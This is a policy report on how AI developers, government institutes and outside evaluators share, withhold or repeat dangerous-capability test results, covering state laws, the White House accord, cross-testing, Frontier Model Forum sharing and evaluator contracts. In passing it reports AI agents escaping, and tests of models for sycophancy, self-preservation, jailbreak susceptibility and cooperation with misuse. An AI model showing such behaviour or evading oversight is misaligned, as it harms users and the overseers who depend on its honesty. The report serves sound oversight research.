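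Under the order, the government asks developers for access to their models, but not for the results of tests the developers have already run. If government testers receive a model without those results, they have to repeat the developer's basic tests or do without them. The detailed testing framework may include requests for more, but outsiders can't check. CBS News reported that the White House had finalised the framework by early August and still hadn't published it in September. Neither the government nor the companies have to release the results or disclose who took part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said publicly that the company had submitted GPT-6 Astra.

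Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026) describes a provision that could matter more for repeated testing. It permits but does not require the government to share its assessments of models' capabilities with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate". The government might share an assessment only with the company whose model it tested, or also with competitors. The order also makes access to models subject to confidentiality, intellectual-property protection and nondisclosure requirements, according to NTD's *Trump Signs AI 'Cyber Defense' Executive Order* (2026), and these would probably limit what the government could tell a developer about a rival's model.

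The federal testing centre, CAISI, has meanwhile made less information public. The government has renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. In November, the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research, and that members of Congress had been asking since August why its reports on AI systems had stopped. Every developer could read those reports for free. The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, so it has good reason not to repeat tests that others have already done.

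Three federal agencies published voluntary incident response practices in October, after AI agents escaped over the summer. The reporting phase recommends notifying the government about incidents during training and evaluation, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, which includes cases that the state laws may miss.

The White House accord of 29 September relies on companies to supervise themselves. Six companies signed the one-page document. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes it as a set of voluntary commitments to safety policies, risk reviews, audits and third-party evaluations. The companies promised to set up internal controls to monitor models during training and deployment, and a team to check that those controls work.

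CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that officials met the signatories on 3 December and set dates. Each company is to form its internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of December 2026. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum standards for its internal controls and will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

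The auditors should therefore be in place a year before Illinois requires them. The Illinois law also specifies what an audit report must contain and makes the developer publish a redacted copy, whereas the milestones the White House announced don't require developers to publish anything about test results, or to send them to the government or another developer. As of early November, the administration hadn't said how it would monitor compliance. A government task force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the start of February 2027, and it could recommend stricter requirements.

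### What public model reports contain

Because the state laws require only summaries, the developer decides how much to explain. Suppose it writes that a new model scored 62% on a set of virology questions and calls this "below expert level". A reader can't tell whether the questions were relevant to making a weapon, whether the model refused to answer some of them, or who the experts were.

*STREAM (ChemBio)*, the reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks, lists what the developer should add:

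- which threat the questions relate to, what score would establish or rule out a dangerous capability, and an example question with the model's response;
- how many questions there were and of what type, who or what graded the answers, and how the developer checked the grading;
- the exact model version, the safeguards that were active, and the elicitation methods;
- the average or best score, its uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other test conditions;
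- how the developer recruited the experts, how they scored, and how their test differed from the model's;
- what the developer concluded, what evidence would prove it wrong, and whether it registered those conditions in advance.

These details might show that the "experts" were graduate students working outside their field, or that the model had declined a third of the questions. Developers following the standard also report how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and whether they disagreed about them. The timing is useful to know because staff are unlikely to examine a dangerous score carefully if they receive it the night before a launch.

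Real model reports have had gaps of this kind. For its o3 model, OpenAI used a version of ProtocolQA, a published benchmark about laboratory procedures, but replaced the multiple-choice questions with open-ended ones. This made the test harder and more realistic, but readers could no longer directly compare o3's score with scores on the original version. They can allow for such a change only if the developer documents it well. In other cases, developers have claimed that a model beat the human average without saying how expert the humans were.

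Developers have good reason to omit some details, since an example question about a pathogen could be an information hazard. In that case, STREAM recommends giving the details to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, and including that party's statement in the published report. Readers then know that someone outside the company has checked the details, though they still can't do so themselves.

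STREAM assesses only the reporting, so a developer could meet every criterion while describing a bad evaluation. It is also voluntary. California and Illinois encourage developers to match industry best practice in their disclosures but require only the summaries. Even a very complete report may not let a second laboratory repeat the test, because the model version, harness or questions may be private.

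Most releases by Chinese developers come with no published safety results, judging by a count from the research firm SemiAnalysis. The Indian Express reports that the firm examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. SemiAnalysis found a published safety result that it could match to the specific model for 31 of them (3.6%). For nine models (1.1%), the result was available by launch.

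The count includes results on toxicity, privacy and refusals, so the number of releases with dangerous-capability results may be well below 31. But the 857 releases average about 95 per company, so most of them can't have been frontier models. SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for US developers. Leading US companies have published safety reports for some major launches, but their reporting rate across all releases could also be low.

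No major Chinese developer was found to have released a frontier text model with public results from dangerous-capability tests covering cyberattacks, biology and loss of control. According to SemiAnalysis, China's binding rules mainly cover applications and their effects on users, and don't require developers to test or report based on a model's capabilities. The companies may have run such tests privately. Many of their models are open-weight, so outside groups can test them, but without published results, each group may have to run the same tests.

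### Whether a competitor can use the results

None of these laws requires a developer to give its full results to a competitor. New York's law comes closest to leaving that possibility open, because the state's office may consider additional reporting or publication requirements that would promote safety and transparency. If the office required developers to publish complete results, competitors could read them, although developers would probably keep their right to redact.

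New York can also pass confidential internal-use summaries to other government bodies. Narayan proposes that states exchange such reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. This could stop several governments from asking a developer the same questions, but rival developers would not see the reports because only government bodies would have access.

Suppose company A pays 40 virologists to attempt 200 laboratory-planning tasks, and company B is planning a similar study. If A has signed the European code, its report to the AI Office describes the tasks and compares the model's score with the virologists'. Company B can't see that report, but it can read A's system card. If the card meets the STREAM standard, B will learn how A recruited the virologists and how well they did, but it will see only one example task. B can't test its own model on the full set, so it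 still has to pay for its own baseline.

Publishing all 200 tasks would solve this for B but risk contamination. B also wouldn't get the tasks until around A's release, which might be too late for B's current model.

A good public report can still save B some design work, for example by describing a route of attack that B hadn't considered or showing that a public benchmark has become too easy. But the state laws don't require such explanations.

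The AI Office receives detailed reports from several developers, so it could tell A and B that they had paid for almost the same baseline and suggest that they share the cost next time. The code doesn't require the Office to do this.

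## How developers and government institutes exchange results

Developers and government institutes can exchange results by private agreement, without the AI Office as an intermediary. Several have done so since 2024, but there is little sign that any of these exchanges let a developer skip a test.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI ran its own safety tests on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic ran its own on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. All six models were already public. Each company used the other's API, the connection software uses to send requests to a model. Each also relaxed some of its own external filters that would have interrupted the tests, but the models kept any tendency to refuse they had learned in training.

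Most of the tests measured how the models tend to behave rather than the limits of what they can do. Anthropic looked for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), whistleblowing, self-preservation and support for human misuse, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*. The misuse tests come closest to a dangerous-capability evaluation, but a model that agrees to help plan an attack may still give useless advice.

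In Anthropic's tests, o3 and o4-mini behaved about as well as Claude or better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated more readily with simulated misuse, including requests about biological weapons. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy. OpenAI found that the Claude models followed a developer's instructions well when a user tried to override them, but were easier to jailbreak (trick into ignoring their safeguards) than o3 and o4-mini.

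OpenAI also used factual questions to test whether models make things up. The Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of them, while OpenAI's models answered more often and made more mistakes. Reporting refusals and errors separately was useful to readers because Claude would rank higher if scored by fewest wrong answers, but o3 might rank higher by most right answers.

Both companies cautioned against treating the results as a ranking. OpenAI said an exact comparison wouldn't be fair because each company knew its own models much better and had different access to them. Anthropic warned that its artificial scenarios might not predict behavior in ordinary use. SQ Magazine notes that the companies ran the tests before the launch of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Both models were out by the time the results appeared on 27 August, so the results were already dated.

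OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models to understand problems that each company's own tests may have missed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025). The exercise probably saved no testing, because both companies had already tested and released these models. But each company used tests it had built separately, so the exercise could reveal more than repeating the original tests would.

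### The 2026 talks

OpenAI and Anthropic came close to a more formal arrangement in 2026, according to the headline of The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI*. The agreement would have been legally binding and given each company API access to the other's commercial models, according to Rai's *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (2026). Neither company could have retained the other's data from the tests.

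Rai described the negotiations as continuing. Two days later, Ehsan (2026) wrote in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* that the companies had reached the contract stage and then abandoned the deal for unknown reasons. This is weak evidence about how the talks ended, because it comes from an investment site relaying a podcast's summary of other reporting. But there was no public sign of a completed second exercise by December 2026.

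Ehsan suggests two reasons why cross-testing deals are hard to close. A tester could use a model's answers to train a cheaper imitation, a practice called distillation. A rival's warning also creates a written record, which could be used against the developer in court if it released the model anyway and the model caused harm. Elon Musk has also raised this legal risk. Under a voluntary deal, only participating companies run it, so Ehsan expects cross-testing to last only if everyone has to do it.

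The liability argument is plausible, though nobody has shown that liability concerns ended these talks. Fear of the record also gives a developer more reason to fix the problem before release. Under mandatory cross-testing, a competitor might exaggerate a warning to delay a rival's launch, so someone independent would have to judge whether the danger was real.

The promise not to keep data could also make the results less useful. If it covered the models' answers, the tester could report that a model had failed but couldn't keep the transcripts needed to check the grading. The companies could have avoided this by leaving the transcripts with a third party.

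### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

A broader arrangement already exists among six companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025, they signed a voluntary agreement to share information through the Frontier Model Forum. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories of information:

- vulnerabilities, such as a new jailbreak or a way to corrupt training data;
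- threats, such as signs that a particular group is trying to gain unauthorised access to a model;
- "capabilities of concern", such as a model's ability to help with a chemical or biological weapon, attack computer networks or act autonomously.

Results of dangerous-capability evaluations would fit in the third category. Members may use what they receive only for listed safety and security purposes. One is to inform their own evaluations, including automated benchmarks and red-teaming, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026).

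Suppose company A finds that its new model can guide a novice through a difficult step in making a nerve agent. The agreement is voluntary, so A can decide whether to tell the other five companies. If it does, company B could add that step to its own tests. A could send anything from a one-sentence warning to the full task set with its human baseline, but only the full set and baseline would save B much work.

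The Forum hasn't published how a report gets from one company to another. It mentions legal and technical infrastructure for confidential exchange, with safeguards for intellectual property and compliance with competition law. In an early trial, when Anthropic published several jailbreaks, the Forum helped notify researchers doing similar work at other member companies. The public doesn't know who decides which members receive a report, how quickly they get it, or whether they have to say what they did about it.

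Information about the agreement's use comes mostly from the Frontier Model Forum itself. Its February 2026 update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, reports that members have exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. The Forum also used the agreement to develop evaluation datasets for biology and cybersecurity prompts that could serve either harmless or harmful purposes. This is the most promising detail for reducing duplicated work, because six companies could use one dataset instead of building six. The Forum gives no figures for the number of reports, the tests avoided or the time saved.

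The clearest independent report of the agreement in use concerns a commercial problem. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*, the three companies were using the Forum in April 2026 to share signs that competitors, especially in China, were distilling their models. OpenAI confirmed its participation. Unauthorised distillation creates safety risks, because the copy may lack the original's safeguards, but US officials estimate that it also costs American developers billions of dollars a year in profit. All three companies gain financially when one warns the others about a copier. A developer that shares an expensive human baseline with its rivals gets no such benefit unless they share something equally useful in return.

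The agreement also leaves out many developers whose models matter, including Chinese companies and xAI, which aren't members. The Frontier Model Forum plans to try sharing with other frontier companies. Governments don't automatically receive the reports either. According to the Forum's slides for a May 2026 NIST workshop, it isn't involved in mandatory incident reporting.

The Forum wants to keep voluntary sharing separate from legal reporting duties. If telling its peers about a near miss obliges a company to file a report with a regulator, it will probably share fewer near misses. That is a good reason not to make sharing itself trigger a duty, but it doesn't justify exempting the event, because a company could then tell its competitors about a serious danger without telling the regulator.

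### Joint testing by government institutes

Government institutes don't compete for customers, so they may be able to share results more easily than developers can. In late 2024, the British and American institutes jointly tested two models before release, an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The tests covered biology, cyberattacks and software development. The institutes published joint reports, but in cybersecurity they used different sets of challenges and gave their scores separately, so neither score replicated the other.

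The wider network of ten members, founded in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, started with easier subjects than dangerous capabilities. For its first joint exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. They measured its general academic knowledge, its performance in several languages, and its tendency to invent facts when answering from a supplied text. The main lesson was that small differences in how institutes set up the same test could affect the results.

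An exercise in July 2025 tested agents, which brought it closer to evaluating dangerous capabilities. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led the part on cybersecurity. The participants ran public benchmarks on both open and closed models. They wanted to learn how to run such tests across institutes, not to establish what the models could do, so a developer couldn't have used the scores as evidence that its model was safe.

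This work led to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a best-practice document that the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published in July 2026. It distinguishes how testers obtain a model's answers from how they grade them. Testers who want to compare models should always grade answers the same way, but they may vary the prompts and settings when the aim is to find the most that each model can do.

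Two institutes that follow this advice could each use their best harness and exchange their grading rubrics, graders and samples of marked answers. If their scores still differed, they could regrade each other's transcripts. If regrading removed the gap, the difference would have come from the grading. Otherwise, they would look at the elicitation or chance variation.

In the document, the network asks evaluators to report the purpose of the test and define exactly what it measures. They should also record what each benchmark is claimed to measure and how well the evidence supports that claim. The network suggests considering whether others have published results on the same benchmark, because these can help validate a new result.

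However, the guidance covers only a small part of dangerous-capability testing. It leaves out uplift studies, red-teaming and tests that need specialist judgment, and it refers readers elsewhere for problems specific to testing agents. It also doesn't cover how to interpret results, so two institutes could follow every recommendation, get the same score on a set of virology questions, and still disagree about whether the model was dangerous.

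### What the US and UK should share with the network

The American and British institutes often test models before release, while most other members have much less access. This raises the question of how much of their results the two institutes should share with the others.

There is a strong case for institutes to share at least the conclusions of their tests. A model that can attack hospital networks is as dangerous to hospitals in Kenya or Canada as to those in Britain, and their governments need time to prepare. Sharing would also let an institute with a small budget spend it on tests in its country's own languages instead of repeating basic tests that the British institute has already run.

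One argument against sharing results with eight more governments is that developers could withdraw the two institutes' access to unreleased models, which is voluntary and subject to confidentiality terms. Another is that some tests draw on secret intelligence that neither country could share with every member.

The European Union's membership in the network may also discourage sharing, because the Commission can fine developers. The Frontier Model Forum's brief warns that sharing quickly loses its value when participants fear regulatory penalties. A developer might well give the British institute less if it expected the findings to reach the Commission. This worry is weaker for companies that have signed the European code, because they already give the AI Office their results around release. Sharing through the network would mainly mean that the office gets them earlier.

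The two institutes could reasonably share different information with different members. They lose almost nothing by giving all ten members their grading methods and corrections to faulty tasks. When they confirm that a model is dangerous, they should also tell every member before its release, but withhold the prompts that produced the finding. Governments that already exchange secrets could keep transcripts and intelligence-based threat models among themselves. A member that received only the finding couldn't check it, but could still act on it if it trusted the institute that sent it.

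### Coordinated disclosure of dangerous capabilities

A proposal from June 2024 describes how such warnings could reach the people who need them. O’Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, borrow the idea from computer security. There, someone who discovers a software flaw usually tells the maintainer privately and gives them time to repair it before publishing. The proposal does the same for dual-use capabilities, which can serve both defence and attack. It works as follows:

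1. A "finder" obtains evidence that a model has a dangerous capability. The finder could be the developer, a government tester or an independent researcher.
2. The finder reports it privately to a coordinator inside the US government, either voluntarily or because the law requires it.
3. The coordinator sorts the reports and passes the noteworthy ones to "defenders", mainly working groups of government agencies, each with a lead agency for its type of risk. AI companies and others who can help may also act as defenders.
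4. The defenders analyse the capability and respond. Agencies can protect vulnerable systems, developers can strengthen safeguards, and companies that supply computing power can add security.
5. The public learns of the capability later, once the defenders have had as much time as possible.

In one of the proposal's examples, a developer discovers before release that its model is unusually good at cyberattacks. Government and industry then use that ability to strengthen critical infrastructure. In another, improvements to an open-source biology tool make it better at designing pathogens, and the government tracks the tool's progress while gradually developing countermeasures.

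The comparison with software is limited because a software flaw usually has a maintainer who can repair it, which ends the danger for everyone who installs the repair. No similar repair can end society's exposure to a model that helps make pathogens, and other developers may soon have equally capable models. Secrecy may also provide little time to prepare. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra less than five weeks after announcing that the model might be "Critical" in cybersecurity. That could be enough time to warn power companies, but probably not enough for them to replace old equipment.

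O'Brien and colleagues also expect problems with what finders report. Many of the experts they interviewed considered existing definitions of dangerous capabilities too vague. A company that fears punishment for not reporting might report everything and overwhelm the coordinator with trivial cases, while one that doubts its report would be legally protected might report nothing. O'Brien and colleagues recommend a common language for describing and ranking capabilities, similar to the schemes security teams use to decide which software flaws to deal with first.

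The proposal could reduce some testing, though that isn't its main purpose. The coordinator would pass on findings of danger, which other developers can reuse more easily than findings of safety. But it wouldn't normally pass on the many tests that found nothing, so a second developer might repeat them. To prevent that, the coordinator would also have to keep a list of completed tests.

The United States hasn't adopted the full system. The reporting duty that O'Brien and colleagues hoped to strengthen came from a 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The June 2026 order and the state reporting laws include parts of the idea. But nobody has the coordinator's job of receiving findings from every source and making sure the right defender acts on them.

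### Every Eval Ever

Results are also hard to exchange because organisations record them differently. One file may call a model "GPT-4" while another uses a dated version name, and a third may give a score without the prompt. Every Eval Ever tries to solve this with a common format and a public repository that anyone can contribute to. *Evaluation Cards* took most of the data it analysed on individual runs from Every Eval Ever.

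A record can hold an overall score, the result for each question, or both. It also has fields for settings such as the prompt template and maximum output length, and for whether the developer, an outsider or both together ran the test. Converters translate results from several common testing programs, including Inspect, which the UK's AI Security Institute created, so teams using those programs don't have to copy their results by hand.

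The question-level records are the most useful for avoiding repeated work. Suppose two laboratories report scores of 60% and 70% on the same 200 questions. Nobody can tell from the totals alone why they differ. The individual answers might show that the first laboratory's model ran out of space on 20 long questions, which would account for the whole gap and mean that only those 20 need to be rerun.

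The repository leaves merging duplicate entries to whoever analyses the data. *Evaluation Cards* had to build a separate system to recognise when different names meant the same model or benchmark. Someone searching the raw files for an earlier test could easily miss it.

It isn't clear whether the repository holds any results from dangerous-capability evaluations. Scores on public hacking or virology benchmarks would fit the format easily. Private results are unlikely to appear there, because anyone can read the repository, and question-level records could expose both the hazardous material and the answers. Developers and institutes could still exchange comparable files privately by using the same format on a closed server, but they would need to agree on extra fields for details such as a cyber range's network settings and the safeguards that testers had switched off.

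### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Such evaluators can observe a model during training, so they don't have to rely on what the developer writes about it afterwards. If one organisation works inside several companies, it might also notice when they repeat each other's tests or share a mistake.

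Anthropic moved first, naming the consulting company Accenture as a partner on 18 September in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, the non-profit that measures time horizons, had also begun work. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, METR has six people there, with company computers, office space and access to internal tools broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors.

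OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI says the arrangement fulfils its commitments under the White House accord, which called for less.

METR therefore has agreements with both companies, but its team at Anthropic can't privately pass on what it learns. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that the team has signed binding confidentiality agreements and that even METR colleagues working with Anthropic on other projects can't see its work. Anthropic also generally withholds its models' architecture, because evaluators may work for other companies and the details could leak. It may share those details after an internal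 review when the stakes justify it.

Findings can still reach competitors through publication. METR may publish its conclusions about risks, incidents and Anthropic's practices, and OpenAI could then read them. Anthropic cannot veto publication. It can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can say publicly if it considers the redactions excessive. The terms for sharing OpenAI findings outside the company are less clear.

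Publication is better for the public than a private channel between companies, but it may be too slow for an urgent problem. Suppose METR's team at Anthropic found that a contractor's test environment was connected to the internet, as Irregular's was, and that OpenAI used the same contractor. Unless the confidentiality terms made an exception, the team would have to publish the warning or persuade Anthropic to pass it on. The contracts should allow an immediate warning to anyone in danger, limited to the facts needed to stop the test.

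The evaluators' independence is also in dispute. Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work, and the two companies already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes an open letter from evaluators who argue that nobody should evaluate a developer while having other significant business with it. An evaluator that depends on a developer for much larger contracts may hesitate to publish a finding that would help the developer's competitors.

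Informal contact also carries risks. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believe they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whichever account is right, staff need written rules on what they may tell an evaluator, because without them cautious employees will say very little.

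Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a body that might write some. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the body is modeled on FINRA, through which American securities brokers regulate themselves. The companies hope to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. It could require every evaluator to use the same reporting format and to send urgent warnings to all affected developers. But the companies being evaluated would be its founders, and they could also agree on rules that keep most findings inside each company.

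## What keeps results confidential, and ways to share them in part

Even developers that want to exchange findings have reasons to withhold part of an evaluation. That part may contain trade secrets, details that would help an attacker, or test questions that lose their value once models train on them. Competition law may also limit what rivals can tell each other. Each concern applies to a different part of an evaluation, so a developer may have good reason to withhold its prompts but not its score.

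### Trade secrets

EU law treats information as a trade secret if it isn't generally known, has commercial value because it is secret, and its owner has taken reasonable steps to protect it. US law is similar. A model's architecture and training methods easily meet this definition. Elicitation methods may too, because the prompts and tools that bring out a model's hacking ability can also make it a better programmer, which customers pay for. Rivals can learn from an unreleased model's results what is coming and roughly when.

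Developers can also reveal secrets by accident. Charnock and colleagues cite research on inferring a model's size and architecture from log-probabilities, which show how much probability the model assigns to each possible next word. But a developer can leave out the log-probabilities and still report the score, its uncertainty, the token budget, the type of task and the human baseline, which wouldn't be enough for a rival to rebuild the model.

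Article 78 of the EU's AI Act requires the Commission, and anyone else involved in applying the Act, to respect the confidentiality of the information they obtain and to protect trade secrets, including source code. Officials may ask only for data they strictly need, and must delete it when they no longer need it. These rules are sensible for security, but they could make it harder for the AI Office to build a library of old results that would show developers which tests they can skip.

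California, New York and Illinois protect trade secrets by letting developers redact the documents they publish. California also exempts developers' confidential filings from its public-records law, so a competitor can't get them by asking the state.

A bad score is harder to defend as a trade secret than an elicitation method. A developer might lose customers who learned that its model helps novices work with pathogens, but they would leave because of the finding itself, not because a rival had copied anything.

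### Hazardous details and test questions

Some test sets include detailed questions and answers about making weapons. ISED recommends that evaluators keep these private and instead share how they created and checked the set, general information about its contents, and perhaps some invented examples. Evaluators can send a working jailbreak securely to the model's developer or a government institute, which can use it to improve safeguards.

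Results can be hazardous even if the test questions stay private. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, warns that leaked results could point malicious actors towards research they wouldn't otherwise have considered promising. It is probably safe to publish that a model gives novices substantial help with toxins, but not to name the production step where it helped most.

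Even harmless test questions may need to stay secret to prevent contamination. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) cites a study that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in roughly half of 31 models. ISED suggests publishing only part of a test set and keeping the rest private as a check. If a model scores 80% on the published questions and 60% on equally hard unpublished ones, it was probably trained on the published ones. The unpublished part has to be large, because a developer can use the published questions to generate similar ones for training.

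An evaluator may want to keep its test questions secret from the developer, but when it tests a closed model through the developer's API, the developer receives every question in plain text. The developer may promise not to store the questions, but the evaluator can't easily check. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current methods of outside testing do especially little to protect evaluators' privacy.

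Evaluators can publish harmless questions once a test has become too easy to be useful. Many trade secrets also lose their value as newer models replace old ones. Instructions for making a nerve agent, however, stay dangerous, so a rule that released all evaluation files after a set period, such as three years, would need an exception for them.

### Competition law

The main US antitrust statute, the Sherman Act, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat a few kinds, such as price-fixing, as automatically illegal and judge most others by their effect on competition, under the "rule of reason". If two developers told each other about a dangerous result and then both delayed their models, a court might ask whether they had agreed to the delay.

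In 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that companies could share technical information about cyber threats with little antitrust risk, since it differs from information about prices, customers or business plans. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* suggests that AI companies' exchanges of vulnerabilities, incident reports and defensive techniques can be similar to this kind of sharing, while discussions of model capabilities and release timing come closer to violating antitrust law. This complicates sharing the results of dangerous-capability evaluations, which describe capabilities, often just before a release.

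Companies also lack general guidance, because in late 2024 the two agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which dated from 2000. Just Security reports that employees of leading developers frequently cite their lawyers' antitrust concerns as a central reason they don't collaborate more. The International Center for Law & Economics reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were still unsure what they could lawfully share when they began exchanging information about distillation through the Frontier Model Forum.

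In February 2026 the Justice Department and the FTC opened an inquiry into new guidance, and they extended the deadline for public comment to 21 May (Justice Department, *DOJ and FTC Extend Deadline for Public Comment*, 2026). CEI, a free-market think tank, asked for a safe harbour for AI safety and security work, meaning a category of conduct that the agencies would not challenge. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026) proposes a safe harbour for information exchanges in general. Under that proposal, an exchange would be presumed lawful if the information is not strategic, is sufficiently old, and is combined so that it doesn't identify individual companies.

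A score for an unreleased model fails all three conditions, but virologists' average performance on last year's tasks, pooled across several developers, would probably meet them. As a first step, ITIF wants the agencies to restore a 1996 safe harbour for healthcare, which covered surveys run by a third party with data more than three months old from at least five providers. There may not be five frontier developers with comparable data on the same test. The median leading model has also held first place for only about seven weeks, so after a three-month delay most results would arrive too late to help with the next release.

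A bill by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would go further, letting AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese companies' attempts to copy their models, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators tried to attach an antitrust exemption for AI to defence legislation.

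Enforcers are sceptical of an exemption. FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson said he would be "deeply suspicious" of requests for one, and he thinks it could protect large companies from new competitors. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, suggested that existing law already allows safety cooperation and offered to meet any developer with a specific concern. OpenAI also says it doesn't need a waiver to work with Anthropic and Google on safety.

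Most experts on a panel for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an antitrust exemption but saw value in guidance, such as "business review letters", in which the Justice Department says whether it would challenge a proposed arrangement. One panellist cited a Supreme Court case in which engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe work. The Court rejected that defence, so safety may not excuse an agreement that suppresses competition.

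However, the Chamber asked its panel about agreements to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities, and such agreements are much riskier than exchanges of test results. Developers could share baselines, corrected tasks and results for released models without discussing launch timing. Guidance with examples like these would probably be enough for most sharing that reduces repeated work, though private plaintiffs could still sue. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* says the existing statute on joint research gives only partial protection.

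Mandatory sharing with a government institute should carry less antitrust risk than a private exchange, because each company would be obeying the law rather than making an agreement with a rival. The risk could return if the institute passed current results for named models to competitors.

### Contracts with outside evaluators

Outside evaluators normally test unreleased models under contracts that the public rarely sees. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes these contracts as bespoke and finds that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments. The paper's authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and AVERI, which evaluate or audit AI, although not every author endorses every claim.

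A contract settles how much of the model the evaluator can examine. With black-box access, the evaluator can only send prompts and read the output, which sometimes includes the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds some internal data, such as log-probabilities. White-box access gives the evaluator full access to the model's internals and lets it train the model further. Evaluators may also receive the developer's own test results and methods, which lets them look for gaps instead of repeating the developer's work.

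The contract also affects how much time evaluators have. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. An evaluator can run a ready-made test in that time, but will struggle to design a new one for an unexpected ability or to repeat a run that went wrong.

Developers often want to read a report before it is published. When METR published its evaluation of GPT-5 in August 2025, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had required review and approval of the post. METR added that this wasn't true of the other reports on its website. Its later terms with Anthropic are better for readers because they don't allow Anthropic to veto a report.

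There is a reasonable case for some review, because an evaluator might reveal a trade secret without recognising it or misunderstand how the developer set up the model. Developers also mostly grant access voluntarily. If evaluators published whatever they learned, developers could stop admitting them, and the public would learn even less.

A developer that can remove secrets from a report may also be able to remove unfavorable results. Brundage and colleagues point out that public information rarely shows "whether negative findings were softened or withheld". Trask and colleagues cite a study of Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes, which found that one frontier developer had privately tested 27 variants of its model and then published the best. This wasn't a safety test and involved no evaluator's contract, but it shows that a developer can publish selectively when outsiders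 don't know how many results exist.

A contract can protect secrets without giving the developer control over the evaluator's conclusion. The developer and evaluator should agree before the test on what the developer may redact, such as prompts and architecture. The evaluator should always be free to publish its overall finding, the number of tests it ran, how long it had to run them, and whether it considers any redaction excessive. The developer can correct factual errors by a deadline, after which the evaluator may publish even if the developer hasn't replied. Brundage and colleagues also want standard terms of engagement, so that companies can't shop around for a favourable auditor.

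### Tiered disclosure

With tiered disclosure, readers see different versions of the same result. Suppose an outside evaluator finds that a model helps novices produce a toxin. Using ISED's three audiences, it could share the finding as follows:

- The public learns that the model gave measurable help, how large and how certain the effect was, and how many people took part.
- A government institute also receives the tasks, the scoring rubric and selected transcripts under secure conditions.
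- The model's developer receives the exact prompts that got past its safeguards, so that it can fix them.

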